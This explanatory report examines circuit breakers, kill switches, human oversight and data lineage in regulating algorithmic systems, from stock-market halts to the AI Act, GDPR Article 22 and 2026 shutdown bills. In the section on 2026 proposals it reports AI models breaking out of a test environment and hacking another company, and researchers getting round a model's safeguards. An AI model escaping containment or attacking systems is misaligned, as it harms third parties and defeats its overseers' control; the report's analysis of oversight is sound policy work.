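# Circuit breakers, human oversight and data lineage in the regulation of algorithmic systems, and whether they build public trust

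## The three safeguards and what public trust means

Public agencies, banks, hospitals and stock exchanges use computer programs to score, sort and decide cases that people once handled one at a time. Some of these programs use machine learning, and others follow fixed rules simple enough to apply by hand. Regulators have three main tools for keeping both kinds accountable: rules that stop a system, rules that put a person in charge of it, and records that show which data and steps produced a result. Lawmakers often expect these tools to build public trust as well. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, partly to create trust in the technology among citizens. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, describes trust as an end in itself from the regulator's point of view, though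 he gives a practical reason, that people who trust a technology are more likely to use it. A safeguard can make a system safer without increasing public trust or, more worryingly, reassure the public without making the system safer.

### One agency, three safeguards

Suppose an agency pays housing benefit and runs a program that gives every claim a fraud score from 0 to 100. A score above 80 suspends the payment and sends the claimant a letter. On an ordinary day the program scores 10,000 claims and suspends payment on about 200. After 600 suspensions in one day, an automatic stop prevents any more from taking effect until someone has investigated. A caseworker can overrule any single suspension. A log records the files used for each score, any changes made to those files before scoring, and the version of the program.

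The automatic stop is a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically pauses or limits a system when a measured quantity crosses a preset threshold. The best-known examples are on stock exchanges, where a steep fall in an index pauses trading in all shares (a market-wide halt). A kill switch has no preset threshold; a person, firm or authority uses it to stop a system on purpose. Somebody chose the circuit breaker's threshold of 600 in advance. If the agency's director had a kill switch, she would have to notice the trouble when it happened and be willing to act on it. In machine-learning research, "circuit breaker" also names an unrelated training method, which interrupts a language model's internal processing when it begins to form harmful output.

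The caseworker provides human oversight, which means any arrangement that lets people understand, monitor, override or stop an automated system. A human in the loop, in the strict sense, must approve each decision before it takes effect. The caseworker doesn't have that role, because the agency's suspensions take effect without her. The stricter form is hard to apply at scale. In *Agents of change*, a speech given as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) called it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for everything done in finance by AI agents, which are programs that carry out chains of actions on their own.

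The log holds the agency's data lineage, which is a record of where data came from, how it changed, and which models and decisions used it. Its main readers are auditors, people other than the operator who examine whether a system did what the rules require or its operator claims. Laux distinguishes people who can influence a decision as the system makes it from those who can only correct it afterwards, through reviews, audits and appeals. Auditors are in the second group, so the log is most of the evidence they have.

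None of the three safeguards works well alone. If the tax office sends a file with annual incomes in the column where the agency expects monthly ones, claimants seem to earn twelve times what they declared. Their scores climb, and the circuit breaker stops the program at its 600th suspension that same morning. It can do this only because something is counting suspensions. The caseworker who opens the first case can see the mistake in seconds if her screen shows a part-time cleaner earning 10,800 euros a month, but she has no basis for disagreeing if it shows only a score of 91 and two buttons. Somebody must then use the log to find out which of the 600 suspensions came from the bad file and which were sound.

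A slower fault shows more clearly how the three safeguards depend on one another. Suppose an outdated address list adds thirty wrong suspensions a day, all in one district. The daily total rises from 200 to 230, far below the 600 that would trip the circuit breaker, so the system keeps running for years. A caseworker who reviews cases one at a time may also miss the pattern, but an auditor who uses data lineage to group the suspensions by source file will see it. The suspensions still remain in place until someone with the power to lift them acts on her finding.

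Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions for the human reviewer. She must have causal power (she can change the outcome), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation and her options), self-control (she can decide on an action and carry it through, which tiredness or tedium may prevent) and fitting intentions (she wants to reduce the risk). A reviewer lacks causal power if the stop button is broken or if nobody in the office heeds what she does. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options".

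Two welfare schemes that had human oversight on paper fell short in just these ways. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices how EU institutions handle personal data, describes both in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the formal power to change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported. Staff could in theory override the resulting debt notices, but management wanted volume, and many employees passed the notices on without proper review.

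### Where a stop can act

The agency's breaker acts on a single system. A stop can also apply to a whole firm. If the company that built the scoring program supplies thirty agencies, it might have to withdraw the program from all of them at once. A stop can also apply to a whole market, as a trading halt does, including participants who did nothing wrong. Breeden raised the possibility of a similar device for AI that would limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty models caused a meltdown. A government can also order a stop from outside. A bill before the United States Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026, would let the secretary of homeland security order developers of the most powerful systems to limit them or shut them down.

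A wider shutdown contains more of the problem but also disrupts more people unconnected to it. Halting the agency's program delays some fraud checks, while withdrawing it from thirty agencies delays them for many people whose files were in order. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) makes a similar point about the technical layers at which a system can be stopped, from a single chip or an entire data centre up to a network connection or a piece of software. Each layer has an owner who can carry out the order, and this owner may be neither the developer nor the user of the AI. Whoever gives the order therefore has to know where the incident started, which measure would end it with the least disruption, whom to call, and how to check that it worked. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) finds the American proposals dangerously unclear on who acts,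 what they shut off and when they may do it.

Huxiu's *AI Kill Switch 法案* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the bill, distinguishes between stopping a model from producing plans, blocking access to it, and preventing the execution of commands it has already issued. It holds that irreversible harm tends to arise from commands already issued. In the agency's case, the stop prevents further suspensions but does not release the rent money already on hold for 600 households.

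### Trust and its neighbours

Trust is a person's willingness to bear the risk of a system's errors because they expect it to perform well. Researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and Miller (2020) draw two consequences from definitions of this kind. First, trust exists only when something is at stake, so asking volunteers whether they trust a program on a trivial task yields little. Second, people always trust a system to do some particular thing, which Jacovi and Miller call a contract. A claimant may trust the agency's program to get her income right but not to keep her file private, and a survey that asks about "trust in the system" combines the two.

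Trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that trust, whether or not anyone gives it. Measuring it means examining the system, by checking a random sample of suspensions to find out which claimants had cheated and by feeding in a faulty file to see whether the circuit breaker trips. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* that researchers use the same word for a property of the system and for an observer's impression of it, which makes the two easy to confuse. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, distinguish them as actual and perceived trustworthiness. Questionnaires measure only perceived trustworthiness.

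Reliance is behaviour, and the caseworker relies on the score when she lets a suspension stand because of it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that compare people's choices with the correctness of the machine's advice. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Appropriate reliance means telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly. The rate of agreement alone cannot distinguish these, because a caseworker who approves everything will look excellent as long as the program is usually right. Her habit may be automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. People can also rely on a program without trusting it. The claimants have no second housing agency to apply to, so their continued applications are weak evidence of what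 they think of the program.

Acceptance is weaker than trust, since it means only that a person agrees to the use of the system or puts up with it. Researchers measure it by asking people in surveys whether they support or oppose the system, or by counting how many opt out where they have a choice. Perceived legitimacy is the belief that the agency has the right to decide in this way and follows a fair procedure. Researchers usually ask respondents whether the process was fair, whether the authority was entitled to decide, and whether they would abide by a decision that went against them. A claimant might think the program is accurate but still deny that an agency has the right to suspend anyone's rent by machine. Another might think the program makes many errors but is legitimate, because parliament voted for it and people can appeal. A rise in any one of these measures is weak evidence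 of a rise in the others.

### From a working safeguard to deserved trust

Four things must hold before a safeguard produces trust that the system deserves:

1. The safeguard works.
2. People know that it exists.
3. They believe that it works.
4. That belief changes how far they trust the system.

A safeguard can fail to build public trust in several ways. It may not work, as Robodebt's reviews did not. A circuit breaker that works perfectly may stay unknown, because people never receive the letters it stopped. Claimants who have heard of the caseworker may assume she approves whatever the system produces. Or they may think she is careful and competent but trust the program no more than before, because they fear that the agency wants to cut benefits. News of an emergency stop could even lower trust if people had not realized the program might need one.

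Schlicker and colleagues describe a similar process by which actual trustworthiness becomes perceived trustworthiness. People judge a system by cues, and they judge it accurately only if the cues are relevant to its actual quality and visible, and if people notice them and use them correctly. Most of these cues come second-hand. Few claimants will read the log, but they can learn of an auditor's verdict, a certificate or a neighbour's experience, each of which reflects someone else's assessment and may be wrong.

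People can also notice a cue without trusting the system more. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 270 American Reddit users to see an AI assistant with either one function or three. Those who saw three perceived the assistant as more versatile, but the study found no reliable effect on their trust. The experiment tested a cue about abilities, so it doesn't show whether people would respond the same way to safeguards such as stops, reviewers or logs.

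Crossing whether the safeguard works with whether people trust it gives four situations:

| | Claimants trust it | Claimants distrust it |
|---|---|---|
| **It works** | Well-placed trust: the caseworker corrects bad suspensions, and claimants count on her to do so | Misplaced distrust: she corrects bad suspensions, but people with a right to benefit stay away for fear of the program |
| **It does not work** | Misplaced trust: she confirms suspensions unread, and claimants do not appeal because they think someone has checked | Well-placed distrust: she confirms suspensions unread, and claimants keep their payslips and appeal |

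People who distrust a sound system lose its benefits. Misplaced trust does more damage than the table shows, because claimants who feel safe stop appealing, and appeals are one way the agency learns of its errors. The table also leaves out people who have never heard of the safeguard. Jacovi and Miller distinguish distrust, a belief that the system may act against one's interests, from the absence of trust, and much of the public may have no view.

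Even trust in the top left-hand cell can be unwarranted. Jacovi and Miller call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. A user who trusts a program because its screens look good may be right about the program, but she would trust it just as much if it were bad. Their test is to measure trust, make the system worse or better, and measure trust again. If trust does not change, it was unwarranted. For the housing agency, this would mean disabling the breaker without telling claimants and seeing whether their confidence fell, which would be wrong to do to people who have rent to pay.

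### What each kind of evidence can show

Legal texts establish what must exist and who answers for it. They can give the caseworker the power to overrule, which makes it possible for the safeguard to work, but the Polish advisers also had such a power, so having it does not guarantee that the safeguard works. Economic models can show how a stop would work and how it might backfire, but they are only as good as their assumptions about how people behave.

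Field data, such as share prices around a trading halt, record what happened when a real stop occurred. But halts happen on bad days, and nobody can observe the same day without the halt, so analysts have to build a comparison from other days or other shares. Case reports by inquiries and auditors add details that price series lack, such as who saw the warning, who had the authority and which step failed. Most of these reports follow disasters. A stop that worked smoothly rarely prompts an inquiry, so case reports cannot yield a success rate.

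Surveys can directly measure whether people know of a safeguard and believe in it. They are poor at showing that this belief changed anyone's trust, because people who already trust an agency tend to think well of its reviewers. Experiments address this problem with random assignment. In some, researchers test whether a safeguard works, for instance by planting errors in a program's output and counting how many a reviewer catches. In vignette experiments, people randomly receive different versions of a described case and then judge it. If those who read about a caseworker trust the program more, the caseworker made the difference. But the researcher has told participants about a safeguard that real claimants may never hear of, and the participants' own rent is not at risk. To follow all four links at once, a researcher would have to vary both whether the safeguard works and what people hear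 about it, among people who have something at stake.

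## Rules for stopping automated systems

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. The exchanges had no rule for pausing the whole market. Some of the heaviest selling came from portfolio insurance, a strategy in which institutions followed a computer model and sold more share futures as prices fell. These sales pushed prices down further, which led to more selling.

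A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady, an investment banker, investigated the crash and recommended coordinated trading halts in its January 1988 report. It argued that a pause gives brokers and clearing houses time to settle accounts and find out who is still solvent. A pause also gives traders time to think and lets exchanges publish the imbalance between buy and sell orders, which may attract buyers who believe prices have fallen too far. Portfolio insurance worked only if its users could always sell, but no market can absorb unlimited selling in one direction, and the task force argued that a halt rule would make that limit clear in advance. It conceded that halts could trap investors who wanted to get out and could upset their hedges. It wanted shares, options and futures to stop together because they had behaved as one market in the crash.

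The exchanges adopted market-wide halts later in 1988 and have since changed the thresholds after days when they seemed wrong, as Connault (2020) recounts in a review for the exchange operator IEX. The first thresholds were set in points rather than percentages, so smaller percentage falls could trigger them as the index climbed. In October 1997 a fall of 7.2 percent tripped both, and most observers thought the halt unnecessary. The exchanges then widened the first threshold to 10 percent. In the "flash crash" of May 2010 the Dow fell 9.2 percent without triggering a halt, and most observers wished it had. The present rules followed, with narrower thresholds and a broader index, the S&P 500.

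### From a falling index to a halted market

Today's American rules measure the S&P 500 against its close on the previous trading day:

- If it falls 7 percent before 15:25 New York time, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes.
- If it falls 13 percent before 15:25, trading stops for another 15 minutes.
- If it falls 20 percent at any time in the session, the market closes for the day.

Each level can trip only once a day. South Korea has a similar ladder at 8, 15 and 20 percent.

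Suppose the index closed yesterday at 5,000. Today's levels are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000. The index falls to 4,650 at 10:10, and trading stops until 10:25. It recovers to 4,800 and falls to 4,650 again at noon, but trading continues because the first level has already triggered a halt today. If the index reaches 4,350 at 14:00, trading stops until 14:15. If it first reaches 4,350 at 15:40 instead, trading continues until the usual close at 16:00. If it falls to 4,000, trading stops for the rest of the day. If the index closes at 4,400, tomorrow's first level is 4,092.

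A circuit breaker that measures losses from the previous day's close can respond late to a large fall or miss it entirely. If an index closes at 5,000 and climbs to 5,200 the next morning, it has to lose 10.6 percent from that peak before it reaches the halt threshold of 4,650, 7 percent below the close. An index that starts at 5,000 and loses 6 percent a day for five days ends near 3,670, about 27 percent down, without triggering a halt.

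Trading halts automatically, without anyone having to decide on the day. The index provider recalculates the S&P 500 every second, and central data processors alert the exchanges when it crosses a level. The index can lag the market, though, because it uses each share's previous closing price until that share first trades. On 9 March 2020, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 was already down more than 7 percent before the opening bell, but the official index opened only 3.6 percent down because many shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange had yet to trade. The first level tripped at 09:34:13, and Connault calculates that up-to-date prices would have tripped it at 09:30:01.

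During a halt, exchanges keep accepting and cancelling orders but do not match them. After 15 minutes, the exchange that lists a share runs an auction to set a single reopening price. Traders who object to a halt have nobody to appeal to, and an appeal would take longer than the halt.

A single share can collapse while the index barely moves. A separate rule, Limit Up-Limit Down, which regulators approved after the flash crash, covers this case. It bars exchanges from executing trades outside a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band extends 5 percent either way for large-company shares priced above $3, and 10 percent for most other shares above $3. Cheaper shares have wider bands. If a large company's shares averaged $40 over those five minutes, they can trade only between $38 and $42. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $38 and stays there for 15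 seconds, the listing exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes and then reopens it with an auction.

Because the band follows the price, this rule can stop a sudden fall but not a steady one. A share that falls 1 percent a minute stays within a 5 percent band but loses about a quarter of its value in half an hour.

### What trading firms must be able to block or cancel

Other rules put the duty on the firm with the faulty program instead of stopping everyone. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let clients use their connection. The broker must check every order before it reaches the exchange and reject any that would take a client past a preset credit limit, breaks the broker's limits on price or size, or appears to be a duplicate. For example, if a client's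 limit is $10 million, the broker must reject an order that would bring the client's total to $10.2 million.

The SEC's market access rule acts as a circuit breaker for a single firm. Each broker sets its own limits and must keep direct and exclusive control of the checks, and its chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule. The rule doesn't mention a kill switch. The SEC first enforced it against Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software flooded the market with orders in 2012.

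European Union law requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch. The requirement is in RTS 6, a technical standard under MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading. A firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue to which it connects, an ability called "kill functionality" in the standard. It must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Without this data lineage, it would have to cancel every order to be sure of catching the faulty ones. A person at the firm decides when to use the switch, without asking a regulator, and the firm decides when to start trading again.

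Cancellation affects only orders that have not yet been executed. Suppose a firm has bought shares in Paris and is about to sell matching futures in Frankfurt to protect itself against a fall in price. If it cancels all its orders at that moment, it still owns the shares but doesn't have the protection.

EU trading venues must have their own circuit breakers, but the EU sets no common index or percentage for them. Each venue sets its own thresholds and typically compares a new price with both the last trade and an earlier reference price, such as that of the most recent auction. A 2024 revision of MiFID II required venues to publish the circumstances that lead to a halt and the principles behind their settings. It also let national authorities step in when a venue fails to halt a disorderly market. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates national regulators, followed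 in 2025 with technical standards on how venues should choose these settings, but the standards leave the numbers to the venues. Venues can therefore set thresholds that suit thinly traded shares, but European halts are harder to predict than American ones as a result.

### The stop button in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to high-risk systems, the ones with the fullest duties under the Act, such as AI used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 14(4)(e) requires suppliers to build these systems so that the person overseeing one can intervene in its operation or interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This duty does not apply yet because the EU has delayed the high-risk rules.

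The safe state is the harder part to build. If the housing agency's program stops after it has suspended a payment but before it has printed the letter, a claimant loses her rent money and never learns why. A safe stop would finish or undo the cases in progress. What counts as safe varies by product, and the supplier has to work it out.

Article 14 gives the overseer the means to stop the system but sets no threshold for doing so, leaving the decision to her judgement. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities once it has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The authorities can then order the supplier to correct the system or withdraw it. The stop-button clause in Article 14 sets no conditions for restarting, so an overseer could resume use within minutes without the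 fault being fixed.

For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the European Commission itself can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses.

### The shutdown proposals of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Within days two members of Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. A developer without the required switch would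 face fines of up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed a shutdown order would face up to $20 million a day (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A federal cybersecurity agency would determine which companies, models and incidents the bill covers.

Another House proposal from the same week, the FRONTIER Act, defines the emergency much more precisely. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a biological or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The secretary of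 commerce can suspend the model's development, release or use inside the company after finding that such a risk is present or impending.

The FRONTIER Act is also the most specific about what happens after an order is issued. A provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination, expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the risk passes. The developer can demand a quick hearing at which the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of each order.

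A second bipartisan group published the outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The sponsors promise due process. They had not introduced a bill and were still asking experts to comment on the text.

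California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill containing an AI kill switch in 2024 but revived the idea in a September 2026 order to state agencies, as Kuang reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). The order led to a November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. It recommends that companies develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and that the state have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would use this power when a company refuses to contain a system itself, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026)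 reports that the document describes several layers of intervention instead of a simple on-off switch.

In Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised on the report, calls for governing the technology "so that we can build public trust and support responsible innovation". The recommendations have no legal force. State legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority".

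Some Members of Parliament proposed an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would allow regulations to give a minister last-resort power to shut down data centres, or the AI systems running in them, during an AI emergency. The government had not endorsed the amendment, and the House of Commons had not considered it, when A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* appeared. Members of the House of Lords have also called for similar emergency powers, as Kelly reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026). The government tabled its own clause in October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the clause's purpose as learning how AI security incidents occur and preventing repeats, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow.

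The Bank of England's interest in market-wide stops is at an earlier stage, with no trigger or procedure yet to compare with the rest. In the speech that raised the idea, Breeden listed it among the remedies that simulations could explore, along with making markets more resilient and building public-policy goals into AI trading agents. The Bank is running experiments with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to see which features of these agents make them herd.

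### Triggers, restarts and appeals compared

A dash in the table marks a point that the announcements and press reports named above leave out.

| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What stops | Restart | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US market-wide halt | S&P 500 down 7, 13 or 20 percent | Nobody on the day; the rule is automatic | Trading in all shares | Auction after 15 minutes, or the next trading day | None |
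| Limit Up-Limit Down | Price at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | Nobody on the day | One share | Auction after five minutes | None |
| US market access rule | Order exceeds a preset limit | Broker, through automatic checks | That order | Client or broker changes the order or the limit | None in the rule |
| EU kill functionality (RTS 6) | Judgement | Trading firm | Its own waiting orders | Firm decides | None needed, since the firm stops itself |
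| EU venue circuit breakers | Threshold set by the venue | Venue | One instrument on that venue | Under the venue's rules, often by auction | None during the halt |
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Judgement | Person overseeing the system | One high-risk system | No conditions | None in the clause |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Emergency such as loss of control; agency to define | Secretary of homeland security | A developer's AI system | – | – |
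| FRONTIER Act (proposal) | Imminent risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Secretary of commerce | Development, release or internal use of a model | When conditions are met, or after 45 or 90 days | Hearing, then federal court |
| SAFE AI Act (outline) | "Serious and immediate danger" | Federal government | Dangerous models | – | "Due process" |
| California report | Emergency in which a company refuses to act | State | A model | – | – |
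| UK amendment | AI security or operational emergency | Secretary of state | Data centres or AI systems in them | For regulations to settle | For regulations to settle |

The trading rules don't need an appeals process because the halts are brief and automatic. A 15-minute halt does each trader little harm, and nobody can accuse an official of bias when a published threshold triggers it. The AI proposals would stop a product, perhaps for weeks, on one official's judgement. They therefore have a much greater need for a way to challenge the decision, but only the FRONTIER Act sets one out.

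### Objections to the AI proposals

Critics object first to the triggers. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a risk-management blog post, points out that California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" call for judgement rather than measurement. Officials would have to decide under pressure what evidence was enough. The figures in the FRONTIER Act only partly solve this problem. Its threshold of fifty casualties refers to a harm that has not happened, so somebody still has to judge whether that harm is foreseeable. Exchanges get a new S&P 500 reading every second, but nobody publishes an agreed index of how dangerous a model is.

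Legislators could tie shutdown orders to events that people can observe. The Bureau of AI suggests that companies use signals such as a model acting outside its test environment. The FRONTIER Act already lists comparable events, including loss of control and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but it only requires developers to report them. Automatic shutdowns after every such event would have drawbacks, since the 1997 halt shows that even a measurable threshold can stop a market needlessly. Lieu and Moran would leave the definitions to specialists at the cybersecurity agency, who could revise them as they learned more, but companies would not know what the law required until the agency wrote those rules.

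A vague trigger also leaves room for abuse, since an official could call a model dangerous to punish its developer or help a competitor. Smith makes a related complaint in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), that the British government's own clause would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Jacobs answers that the American power would be "targeted". The FRONTIER Act has firmer protections, because its orders expire and the secretary must defend them at a hearing. The Act would also be the only way any federal body could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, though that wording seems to leave other grounds open.

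In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one of these rules to impose export controls on two models from the AI company Anthropic, after a report that researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. The controls covered only foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, Roll Call reported. The department lifted the controls later that month.

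That episode is also relevant to the last objection, that a shutdown would hit people and services unconnected with the danger. A-Team Insight raises this objection to the British amendment. Banks' trading, settlement and risk systems may share a data centre with the dangerous program, so closing the centre would stop them too. The program itself might keep running, because firms design important software to move to another site when one fails. The article accepts that closing a data centre could work when the whole system runs in one place. Otherwise it recommends narrower measures, such as cancelling the program's passwords, cutting its access to other software and freezing its queue of tasks.

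California's layered approach is close to that advice. The state's report also proposes that developers of large systems demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency. American regulators already expect something similar of stock exchanges, which test their market-wide trading halts in advance.

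## Rules for human oversight

The law on human oversight mostly protects people one decision at a time, whereas a shutdown order stops a system for everyone at once. In the European Union, this protection starts with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or, like the refusal of a loan, affects them in a similarly significant way.

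An organisation may still automate such a decision fully if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if she has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let her have a human intervene, give her side and contest the decision. A law that authorises full automation must contain its own safeguards.

Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so an organisation can take a decision out of its scope by giving a person a real part in it. European guidelines, quoted in the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), rule out "fabricating human involvement" to avoid the article. The housing agency's suspensions are solely automated because they take effect before the caseworker sees them, even though she can overrule them afterwards. The agency therefore needs a law that authorises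 the practice.

### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA to delete data she thought was wrong and to explain her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It maintained that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

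The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score to grant or refuse a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. On SCHUFA's reading, nobody would have had to explain the score to applicants, because the lender that made the decision could not explain it and the bureau that could had made no decision. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

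After this judgment, whether a decision is automated depends on how far the score determines what a loan officer does, even if she signs off on the result. The Court gave no percentage. A lender that refuses 97 of every 100 people with low scores will struggle to show that its staff decide, while one that refuses 60 after reading their bank statements has a better case. The EDPS recommends, as good practice and not as a reading of the law, that organisations presume a decision is automated wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

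In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. At present, a lender that relies on the contract exception must explain why full automation is necessary, which is hard if a clerk could do the job. Under the proposed wording, automation could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could make the same decision. Britain, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has gone further. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. The Act permits most fully automated decisions, provided that people can learn of them, respond, contest them and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

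### What the AI Act adds

Article 22 covers any automated processing of personal data, even by a simple formula. The AI Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk AI systems, and the Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. A scheme like Robodebt, which used a fixed comparison of incomes, would probably not be subject to these duties.

Article 14 binds the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

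- understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to monitor it and notice when it behaves oddly;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system recommends decisions that people then make;
- interpret the output correctly, for instance by knowing whether a fraud score of 91 means a 91 percent chance of fraud or only a high rank among claimants;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
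- stop the system safely.

The list describes abilities but does not require specific results. It sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors that an overseer must catch. An overseer can also be fully aware of automation bias and still give in to it.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, objects that nobody has specified who this person is or how to enforce the duty. She is right about the first point, since the Act names no profession or qualification. But a deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

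Remote biometric identification picks people out at a distance by matching their faces or other features against a database. Under Article 14, the deployer may not act on a match, such as a passer-by identified as a missing person, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. One of them can be the system's operator. The EDPS distinguishes sequential checks, in which the second person reviews the first one's verdict, from parallel checks, in which neither knows the other's conclusion. The word "separately" fits parallel checks better, and they also keep the first person's mistake from influencing the second. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. These authorities are among the most likely users of the technology, so the exception could remove much of the protection.

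None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment. For systems built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the duties apply from 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

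The delay could last much longer for some systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that stand-alone systems already on the market before December 2027 are subject to the duties only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. A bank could therefore keep using a 2026 credit model for years without the design Article 14 requires. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they are modified, which would include the housing agency's program if it uses AI. Until then, the agency's claimants depend mainly on Article 22.

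### What makes a review meaningful

The Dutch authority published its document for consultation in March 2025 to help organisations judge whether a reviewer plays a real part in a decision. It is guidance rather than law, and the authority warns against using it as a checklist. The document's advice overlaps heavily with that in the EDPS paper.

A reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome and a practical way to do it. The Dutch Data Protection Authority gives the example of a manager who receives an alert that an employee is underperforming. He sees that the system has linked the alert to the wrong person, but nobody has shown him how to correct it. Staff who could previously work out a solution to fit the case can also lose authority if the system only lets them choose "yes" or "no".

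A human reviewer needs information that the program lacks. An algorithm may flag a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and a supervisor who knows he had a dentist's appointment can correct this. If she has only the program's data, she can do little more than repeat its calculation. But hundreds of figures can overwhelm her. Presentation matters too, because a risk score in red suggests guilt before she has read anything.

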